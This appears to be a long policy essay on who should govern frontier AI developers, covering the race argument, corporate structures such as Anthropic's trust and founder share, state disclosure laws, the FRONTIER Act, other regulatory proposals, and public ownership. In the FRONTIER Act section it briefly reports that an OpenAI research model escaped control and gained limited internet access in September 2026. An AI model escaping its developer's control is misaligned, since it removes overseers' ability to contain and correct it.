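The latest exchange began on November 25, 2026, when Mills reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026) that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. An old company slide that came out in litigation had described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Amodei answered on X the same day that it was absurd to attribute such a view to him. He wrote that society should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security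 (quoted in Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, 2026). He distinguished letting AI govern people, which he opposes, from letting it finish a task such as designing a cancer drug, which he often favours.

Amodei's rivals say similar things. Altman had told *The New York Times*' DealBook Summit that month that gradually handing society's future over to AI was a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*), and Meta's Alexandr Wang gave similar warnings (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*). Amodei accused unnamed competitors of repeating slogans about human control while building the same products as everyone else. That criticism seems fair, and it also applies to his own company. All of them agree that humans should stay in control of AI, but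 the critics want to know which humans, since seven founders controlling a superintelligence would also count as human control.

### The race

Someone can agree that nobody gave the companies authority over other people and still think it would be a mistake for the careful ones to stop developing frontier AI. On this view, the technology will arrive anyway, and it matters who is leading when it does. A developer that drops out can do little except publish advice, while one at the frontier can study the most capable models, show that safeguards are affordable and influence the law.

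The companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Two developers may both think the pace is too fast, and each would rather both slow down than both race. But each most fears slowing down alone, because it would lose customers and influence while the danger remained. Each is better off racing whatever the other does, so both race. In September 2026 Amodei told the public "We need to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. The next month Anthropic filed its plans for investors. Mowshowitz reads them as committing the company to admit outside evaluators, while the rest of Amodei's plan for a slower pace waits until the whole industry joins in. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to automate the work of improving its own models.

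If one of the three leading American companies stopped developing better models, the other two would pass it almost at once. If all three stopped, anyone with enough computers might be able to run an equally good Chinese model by spring 2027. The researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on December 3, 2026, the best model with freely available weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public. In cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI estimated in October that such models were six to seven months behind.

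These figures probably exaggerate how fast a lead would disappear. They compare released models, and the leading American companies have stronger unreleased ones. Some followers also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, and to the extent that they depend on it, they would slow down when the leader did. OpenAI halted training of its most capable models for eleven days in September and was still among the leaders afterwards, so a leading company seems able to pause at least briefly without falling behind.

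A more basic difficulty is that every developer thinks it is the careful one. Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google to develop advanced AI alone. Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted a safer approach, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Both decisions may have put more careful people at the frontier, but both also added a competitor. Suppose the chance of disaster is 6% if a careless company leads and 4% if a careful one does. The careful company reduces the danger by taking the lead. But if its entry makes everyone hurry and the chance rises to 7%, the world would have been safer without it. Nobody has a good estimate of either effect, and the people who rely on the argument have a large financial stake in the answer.

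Amodei also limits the argument. When the CBS interviewer suggested in February that America's adversaries would not hold back, he said, "We can't just be a total race to the bottom." If competition with China does not excuse mass surveillance, a defender of the argument has to explain why it excuses exposing billions of people to a risk of death. The answer may be that better models help America keep up with China, while domestic surveillance does not. Amodei himself made the point about surveillance.

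Even if the race argument is correct, it shows only that no company should stop alone, not that companies should decide. If no company should stop alone, that is a reason for a rule that binds all of them. One legislature could impose such a rule on the three American leaders, but not on Moonshot. The race argument therefore still applies to purely national limits on AI, but it is much weaker against an agreement that China also keeps.

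### Public benefit corporations

Some developers have tried to reduce outsiders' worries by building public purposes into the company itself, usually as a public benefit corporation. In an ordinary corporation, directors work mainly for the shareholders. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) quotes the Delaware statute that applies to both Anthropic and OpenAI. It requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. The benefit named in Anthropic's charter is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

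The farmer in Zambia is one of the people whose interests the directors must balance, but she can't sue to enforce that duty. Under Delaware law only shareholders can, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a company listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. A charity could buy enough Anthropic stock to qualify, but winning would be much harder. Directors who were informed and had no conflict of interest have met the duty as long as some person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved their decision. A board that considered a 1% risk of disaster and judged it worth taking would very likely meet that standard.

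This is weaker than the duty that OpenAI's directors had when a non-profit ran the company. The company's operating agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. The former employee Page Hedley told Frazier that OpenAI had "a legally enforceable obligation to put the public's interest over profits", and that the company's plan to reorganise would end that obligation by default. State attorneys general can enforce a non-profit's purpose, though Frazier doubts that they still have the resources or the political will to hold large companies to account. The newer form does free directors who want to be careful from the fear that shareholders will sue them for it, but it does much less to require them to be careful.

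### Anthropic's Trust and the power of founders

Anthropic added a second device, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), they were to choose one of the five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they can now generally elect and remove a majority of the board.

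The trustees' power to choose directors is real, because the board can dismiss the chief executive, but it is indirect. The trustees have no vote on other matters that go to shareholders, and choosing directors does not let them order a training run to stop. They would have to find directors who would give the order, or replace the ones who would not. No public body appoints the trustees. Under the original design, the sitting trustees choose their successors, so the Trust is independent of investors but not accountable to the public.

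When Anthropic went public, it issued a single share to a company that its seven co-founders control. The share carries no right to profit but has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Ordinary shareholders have one vote per share, but they can never outvote the founders on those matters and can only sell. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will run Anthropic only once enough founders have left. Fortune (2026) had reported in June on a Harvard Law paper that described an earlier override, under which a supermajority of investors could end the Trust. The paper still judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's.

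Founder control is common among technology companies. Mark Zuckerberg has extra voting rights at Meta, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half of the votes at Google's parent, Alphabet. This control can let a cautious founder delay a model without fearing a shareholder revolt, but it protects a reckless founder equally well. It also weakens the argument from accountability, because investors have much less leverage when they cannot remove anyone.

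### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In June 2023 Altman told an interviewer that nobody should have to trust him personally, because "the board can fire me". OpenAI's six-member board controlled the whole company through the non-profit. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat. On November 17, four of the directors removed Altman as chief executive, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving no details.

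Over the weekend investors pressed for Altman's return. By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, to OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and to any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board resigned. The signers included the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. Many employees also stood to lose money, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion. Late on Tuesday the company announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors left the board. A law firm's review concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him.

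No court overturned the board's decision, and probably none could have. The directors had legal control of the organization, but they lost because much of its value was in the knowledge of employees who could leave. If the directors had refused to back down, they might have been left with almost no staff while the same work continued at Microsoft without a public mission. They may simply have been clumsy, and a board that had published its evidence and lined up a respected successor might have kept more of the staff, but one case is not enough to tell.

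People who trust markets can reasonably cite the episode as evidence for their view. Four people made a momentous decision, explained it badly, and had to reverse it within five days because the staff and an investor refused to go along. But the people who prevailed had the most to lose financially from the dismissal, and humanity, which the mission was meant to serve, had no part in either decision. Anthropic's trustees would face the same threat of a mass departure if directors they had chosen dismissed Amodei. If Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, the staff might not need to threaten to leave, because they and the founders could overrule the Trust by voting.

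## The argument for requiring government permission

A third position lets private companies build frontier AI but gives a public body the power to decide whether a model is safe enough and to refuse permission if it isn't. Its supporters agree with the critics that OpenAI should not judge whether its own safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk to other people, but they also agree with the defenders that the companies have the staff and the ideas, and that stopping them altogether would lead to deaths. A permission rule applies before any harm occurs, so it doesn't depend on a company being rich enough to pay for the damage. It also applies to domestic rivals at the same time.

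People use the word "regulation" for arrangements that differ greatly in who makes the final decision. The difference is clear when a company wants to release a model, a government official thinks it is too dangerous, and neither can persuade the other.

- Under a disclosure rule, the company releases the model. It must publish its safety plans and report accidents, and the official can seek a fine if it hides something, but not because it took the risk.
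- An audit adds an outsider who checks the company's work. Some auditors check only whether a company kept its own promises, while others judge whether the promises were good enough. The company still decides, unless the law attaches a consequence to a bad report.
- Under licensing, the model stays unreleased, because the law forbids the activity until a regulator permits it.
- In supervised self-regulation, an industry body writes the rules and punishes members that break them, and a government agency oversees that body. The official prevails only if the agency is able and willing to overrule the industry.

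Licensing and disclosure rules also differ in what happens if the official does nothing, perhaps because the agency is short of staff. Under licensing, the company can't proceed until it has shown that the model is safe and received approval, whereas under a disclosure rule it can proceed unless somebody else shows that the model is dangerous. Since the evidence about catastrophe is thin, this default may determine the outcome in more cases than the wording of any safety standard.

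### Disclosure laws in three states

California and New York enacted frontier AI laws in late 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

California's SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, which MultiState (2025) summarises as incidents that injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages those risks. According to Brookings, before a developer releases a model, it must publish a report on what the model can do and the results of its risk assessments. Developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

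According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), New York's RAISE Act shortens the reporting period to 72 hours, lets a state regulator write more detailed rules and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has the same penalties. It also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, which the law firm Latham & Watkins calls a first.

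None of these laws lets a state official approve or refuse a release. They may not even secure much disclosure. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that Elon Musk's xAI complies with the California law by publishing a short, general framework, and that the state cannot realistically demand more. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) nevertheless considers compulsory transparency the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A state can also hold a company to the commitments it publishes.

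The penalties are very small compared with the companies' income. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $3 million about every 24 minutes. The European Union's AI Act allows larger fines, up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at that rate. It also lets the European Commission require a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model from the European market.

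### The FRONTIER Act

The main proposal in Congress comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In June 2026 they published a long draft called the Great American AI Act, and in July they introduced its core as a separate bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and sort developers into three tiers, with each tier carrying the duties of the ones below it:

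- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report on each new model it releases and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must register, publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and hire an auditor each year to check that it follows the framework.
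- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. It must hire a verifier, a private organisation with a federal licence, to judge at least every six months whether its precautions are adequate.

Precautions are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh the expected harm from catastrophes. Sven Ove Hansson's objection to adding up harms and benefits applies to this test. The training run in the Zambian farmer example would cause eight million deaths on average, but a verifier who expected the model to save nine million lives could find the precautions adequate. The farmer would have no say, and she might not be among those saved.

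If a verifier finds a company's safeguards too weak, it sends its report and recommended fixes to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. The company has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether that is enough. Within 30 days of the report, the company must pass the verifier's opinion to the Under Secretary. The government can seek up to $1 million a day from a company that withholds records or fails to respond, but the section on verification does not expressly require the company to make the fixes. Bullock had criticised the June draft for the same weakness. The Under Secretary might be able to require the fixes, because the bill calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", though that phrase may refer to the verifiers' own failings.

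According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), only the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, and only on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it. If the company challenged the order, the government would have to justify it. Disobeying could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, roughly 5% of Anthropic's daily revenue, and wilful disobedience would be a crime.

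OpenAI's accident in September shows how much the bill would still leave to the company. OpenAI announced its halt in training five days after the research model escaped. Under the bill, it would probably have had to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, because losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. But limited internet access would hardly have proved an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI would still have decided whether to halt training and when to resume.

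The bill has not advanced far. LegiScan's *US HB9925* records its referral to two House committees. On September 17, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced.

### Proposals with and without a veto

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would give the government early access to new models but no power to block their release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes the bill, part of a package the Virginia Democrat published in July. A developer would have to give the National Security Agency access to a model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The agency could offer guidance, but the company could ignore it and would not have to delay the release until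 testing finished. A company that refused access would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day, an amount Anthropic receives in revenue within a minute.

Warner's bill does improve on the others in one respect. It defines a frontier model by what the model can do, while the state laws and the FRONTIER Act rely on the amount of computing used in training. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Under the FRONTIER Act the Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it, so a developer that reached the frontier with less computing would escape all three tiers.

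OpenAI and Anthropic published their own proposals eight days apart in June 2026. OpenAI's paper on democratic governance would require an evaluation before each release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body within the federal Commerce Department. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, notes that CAISI could not block the release and that the company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework is modeled on aviation and would let the government block a release that failed its tests or reverse one that had already happened. The companies therefore disagree on the central question, which is whether a public body should have the final say over a release. Anthropic's plan would bind Anthropic too, but a company may welcome a test if it expects to pass and its rivals could fail.

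Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, would go further in making public judgment part of the process. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a federal regulator that would set minimum standards for five kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, loss of control and the automation of AI research. Government examiners would test the models and inspect the companies, much as the Federal Reserve's staff supervise the largest banks. The standards would also cover models that a company uses only internally, and no revision could reduce the public's margin of safety. If the regulator and a company disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work on the model would stop until they resolved the dispute. In an emergency, the government could halt a model at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend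 it. The proposal does not specify the size of penalties. The whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against dangerous models. It would also require developers to keep the ability to shut their models down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

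Two other plans rely on private overseers. Leading AI companies have proposed an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), and King & Spalding cite reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with them. FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them, while the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and hears appeals. An AI version could pay for experts whom a government agency could not afford. But FINRA oversees roughly 3,000 firms and could easily lose any one of them, whereas an AI body would depend on a handful of direct competitors. Any of them could badly weaken it by leaving, unless the law made membership compulsory.

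Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the government license competing private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, and a certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. The FRONTIER Act also uses licensed private verifiers, but it requires the largest developers to hire one and gives the protection from lawsuits to the verifier.

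| Law or proposal | Who sets the standard | Who can block a release | Largest penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer, on topics listed in the law | Nobody | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer, subject to a state regulator's rules | Nobody | $3 million for a repeat violation | Enacted; takes effect January 2027 |
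| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, with a yearly outside audit | Nobody | $3 million for a repeat violation | Enacted; takes effect January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Congress and the Commerce Department; licensed verifiers apply it | Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | $10 million per violation per day; criminal charges if wilful | Bill; had not reached the House floor by September |
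| Warner's Secure AI Act | No binding safety standard; a federal board decides which tests define a frontier model | Nobody | At least $100,000 a day | Bill; introduced in July |
| ARI blueprint | A federal regulator | The regulator; courts review emergency orders | No figure | Proposal |
| OpenAI's paper | CAISI, working with the companies | Nobody | Damages after severe harm | Proposal |
| Anthropic's framework | Government tests | The government | Blocked or reversed release | Proposal |
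| FINRA-style body | The industry, under federal supervision | The industry body, if it has that power | Fines or expulsion, if it copies FINRA | Under discussion |
| Ball's private overseers | Licensed private bodies | Nobody; joining is voluntary | Loss of certification and legal protection | Proposal |

### Rules that the companies helped to write

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its rules or its regulator that they serve the industry instead of the public. Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of wanting rules too heavy for smaller rivals to meet. Other critics of AI regulation fear that capture would instead produce rules too light to affect the leading companies much.

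The state laws look more like the second kind. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which follows these bills up to June 2026, finds that the strictest ones failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required annual audits and set penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost, or 30% for later violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model with $1 billion in computing costs, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53, the law that passed.

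New York's bill changed in a similar way. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred some risky releases (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul approved it on condition of an amendment that brought it much closer to California's, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, and it passed the state House unanimously, the Daily Herald reported. Later amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic and others and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens, according to the radio station Rewind 93.5.

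None of this proves regulatory capture. Developers know more than anyone else about how their models fail, and a legislature that never consulted them would write bad rules. ARI draws a sensible distinction between letting companies contribute to a standard and letting them write it. Not everyone in the industry favours these rules, either. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, complained that the audits in the June draft would endanger trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Illinois also imposed an audit that no other state required, and two companies that would have to pay for it supported the bill.

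A statute whose wording a company suggested still has public authority, provided that elected lawmakers understood it and could have chosen otherwise. What the lawmakers authorised matters more to the complaint about authority. The three state laws make a company explain a risk to strangers, but they leave the release decision to the company, so no one else has to approve that risk. This helps with accountability but does not meet the demand for public authorisation. A licence that a regulator can refuse does meet it, at least for the citizens whom the regulator serves, even if companies helped to draft the test. The farmer in Zambia would still have no vote, but a regulator required to count foreign deaths would protect her better than a company that answers mainly to its shareholders.

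A FINRA-style body would be hard to defend on this ground if the companies created it themselves, because its authority would come from the firms it was supposed to govern. Seth Lazar made the same objection to Facebook's Oversight Board. The FINRA-style body would need statutory authority and a public agency with real power to overrule it.

Capture can also happen after a good law passes. In Illinois each company will choose and pay its own auditor. Bullock expects a race to the bottom, in which auditors win business by causing their customers as little trouble as possible. He thinks federal conflict-of-interest rules and revocable government licences could prevent this. The FRONTIER Act contains both. Fathom, a group that promotes private verifiers, argues that competition between verifiers will improve their methods. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank,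 likes the flexibility of a law that licenses verifiers instead of fixing technical standards that may soon be out of date.

But the bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. An injured person would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, so a merely careless verifier would owe nothing. ARI thinks few things could be worse for safety than a thriving market of verifiers with that immunity. Under ARI's plan, companies would pay into a fund run by the regulator, which would then pay the verifiers. No verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer, and the government would eventually choose one of the two verifiers for each kind of risk. These precautions seem well justified, since a verifier with perhaps five possible customers can't easily risk offending one.

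### Preemption of state law

Congress can preempt state laws, meaning that a federal law displaces them. The June draft would have preempted any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good, because nobody could be sure how many state laws those two words would displace. The narrower FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on frontier developers concerning transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk. Its sponsors' summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

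The companies want one national rule instead of fifty, which is reasonable because a model released in one state is normally available in all of them, and a single state has a weak claim to decide for the whole country. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three existing state laws as so similar that they already work as a national standard. The burden of complying with different state rules is therefore modest for now.

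Timing is a more serious problem. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on OpenAI's paper, warns that Congress could remove the state laws before the federal system that replaces them is working. The FRONTIER Act would give large developers a year to publish their federal frameworks, and the largest would not need a verifier until a year after the government licensed the first one. If preemption took effect immediately, California would lose its power to enforce published frameworks during the year before the federal ones were due. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal one begins.

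States can also act when federal officials are captured or uninterested. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said that many in Washington were "captive to special interests", the Springfield Business Journal reported. ARI would let a company satisfy a state rule by obeying a federal one that was at least as protective, and would leave states free to demand more. That would keep most of the benefit of a single rule, but companies would still have to follow the strictest state's rule wherever it exceeded the federal standard.

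### The shortage of expertise in government

A regulator that cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one may do little good, however much authority it has. Some of the tests it would need do not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that experts have no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself. It also notes that OpenAI's paper leaves CAISI to develop the methods with the companies whose models it would be testing. The best evaluators can also earn far more at a developer than at a regulator. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, an amount Anthropic takes in about every 13 hours.

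Under a licensing rule, an understaffed agency could delay every model, including ones that would save lives. Under OpenAI's plan, the same agency would miss its deadlines and companies would release models untested. A legislature that underfunds the regulator is therefore in effect choosing between these two errors, whatever standard it writes into the law.

Bullock thinks the shortage is a reason to start now, because an agency needs years to build expertise and cannot do so in the middle of a crisis. He would give the legal powers even to an indifferent Commerce Department, since a later one might use them. He thinks the federal government can do this work far better than Illinois can, and it is already holding up some releases informally, under unpublished criteria. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that because there are only about five leading developers, government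 examiners could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. ARI would therefore begin with government examiners and add private ones only after the regulator had certified that enough competent ones existed. The government would still do some examinations itself so that it could tell when a private verifier was wrong.

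## The argument for public ownership and citizens' assemblies

A licensing agency can refuse to license a model, but it does not choose what the company builds next, what values the model follows or who receives the profits. Some people think the public should decide those things as well. One group wants the public to own half or all of each large AI company. Another wants ordinary citizens to write the rules, either in assemblies chosen by lot or by voting on a constitution for AI models.

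The case for public ownership has two parts, which support different policies. The first is that the public has a claim to some of the wealth from AI, because developers trained their models on books, songs, journalism, computer code and conversations that hundreds of millions of people produced. The second is that ownership brings control, because shareholders elect a company's directors, and directors can cancel a training run before any regulator knows about it. A yearly payment to every citizen would give the public a share of the wealth but no control over the companies.

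### The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a detailed plan for public ownership, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on June 18, 2026. The bill would put half of every large AI company into a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund that a government owns. Alaska set one up with its oil revenue 50 years ago, and in 2025 the fund paid each resident $1,000.

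Companies would pay the tax in shares instead of cash. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to create 100 new ones and give them to the Treasury. Existing shareholders would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. Sanders calls this a one-time tax, which is slightly misleading because whenever a company later issued shares, including as staff pay, it would owe the fund an equal number. New issues therefore could not shrink the public's half. A company that underpaid would have to give up 60%.

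The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. That computing threshold is a tenth of the one in the California, New York and Illinois laws. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would owe the tax, but so would chip makers and robotics firms that have never trained a frontier model. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off the AI part, and the public would own half of only that part. Ninety days seems far too short for a company like Google, which uses the same models in its search engine and other products.

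Seven commissioners would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate them from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, who would consult senior members of both parties for five of the seven seats. The Senate would confirm the nominees for five-year terms. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They could not own shares in the companies or work for them for five years afterwards. Sanders has described the lists as bipartisan, but if one party controlled both chambers, its leaders would draw up all of them. The other party's main protection would then be the limit of four members.

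The commissioners would use the fund's shares to elect as many directors as possible to each company's board. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the shareholders' expense, and nobody could sue them for doing so. Unlike the directors of a public benefit corporation, they could therefore put safety first.

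It is less clear whether they could stop a dangerous training run. With exactly half the votes, the fund could block anything that needed a majority of shareholders, but training runs rarely go to a shareholder vote. If the fund and the private owners each elected half of the board, a tied board could neither approve a new run nor halt one that managers had started on their own authority. At most listed companies, the fund would probably have a majority of the votes cast, because many small shareholders never vote. Anthropic would be harder because of its founders' special share. The bill requires half of every class of stock, so the fund would apparently take half of that share's votes too, and neither side would have a majority.

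### The payments to citizens

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current share prices and proposes to pay out 5% of it a year. That would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. The bill itself, however, only authorises Congress to spend up to 5% a year. Congress would still have to vote for the money and divide it between direct payments and purposes such as health care and housing.

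Raising the cash would also be difficult. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would come from dividends, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms are not profitable. Private shareholders would receive the same dividend per share as the public, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year to deliver $350 billion to the fund. That is more than the AI industry's total expected investment in the United States in 2026, which the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) puts at close to $600 billion. The first payments would probably be well below $1,000.

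In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, Avi-Yonah (2026) considers other ways to raise the money and finds problems with each. Selling shares would reduce the public's stake, perhaps eventually to nothing. The government could use special voting rights to force a dividend, but the proposal was meant to rely on the ordinary rules of corporate governance. Taking new shares every year could leave private owners with almost nothing.

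Avi-Yonah, a tax lawyer at the University of Michigan, still supports public stakes. The bill grew out of work by two law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, who wanted a tax paid in stock, mainly to raise revenue, that would also give the government limited powers over the companies. Avi-Yonah instead thinks the main advantage of a public stake is the power to regulate. He would give the government a golden share, a single share with special control rights, like the one it already holds in US Steel. A golden share with an explicit veto over training runs would avoid the problem of the tied board, and it would take much less from private owners than half their company.

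Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and the Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders might challenge it in court. Some form of public stake is more popular. In June President Trump told reporters about "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public", and OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund. Sam Altman has suggested that the leading AI companies each give up 5%, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). A 5% stake in the companies covered by Sanders's bill, paying out at the same rate, would bring each American about $100 a year and would almost never decide a shareholder vote. Sanders told reporters that he wanted more than Altman did because the public needed "the ability to stand up and say no".

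### Nationalisation

Under full nationalisation, the government would take over whole companies and run them. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs should not control it while other people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives are at stake. In May 2026, the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett argued for nationalising parts of the industry. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, disagrees with them and thinks the state would do better as a referee than as the main player.

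Nationalisation also appears in a bill before the U.S. Senate, though only as an option for officials to study. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part and hand over their code, training data and model weights on request. Those that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the programme would draw up options for managing it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures".

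Congress would have to pass another law before the government could take over anything. Hawley's bill does not even let the department refuse a release because a model did badly in its tests. The bill would, however, give officials experience with the most capable models, and perhaps copies of their weights. A government would need both if it took over a developer in an emergency.

Nationalising all three leading American developers would end the race between them, because one owner could slow them all down. It would also be expensive, since the US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. If a half stake in the companies covered by Sanders's bill is worth $7 trillion, buying them outright would cost $14 trillion, about two years of federal spending. Buying only the frontier developers would cost much less. Researchers who disliked working for the government could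 also leave for a company abroad, much as OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft in 2023.

### Objections to ownership, and some replies

David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, is most worried about what a government would do with the models. In *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, Ma (2026) reports his warning that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun. Sacks thinks a government AI could rewrite history, spy on large numbers of Americans and make public benefits depend on approved behaviour, and he expects conservatives to be among its targets. He admitted that Sanders's proposal appealed to many people, including conservatives, and blamed AI executives for frightening the public.

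A supporter of the wealth fund can answer that a private owner could do many of the same things without facing an election. The commission would have members from both parties and publish its votes every quarter, and none of its five goals concerns what models say about politics. These safeguards would do little under full nationalisation, where the government would run the company itself. Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance also gives Sacks some support. If presidential appointees had chosen half of the company's directors, it might have given in, and a nationalised Anthropic could hardly have refused.

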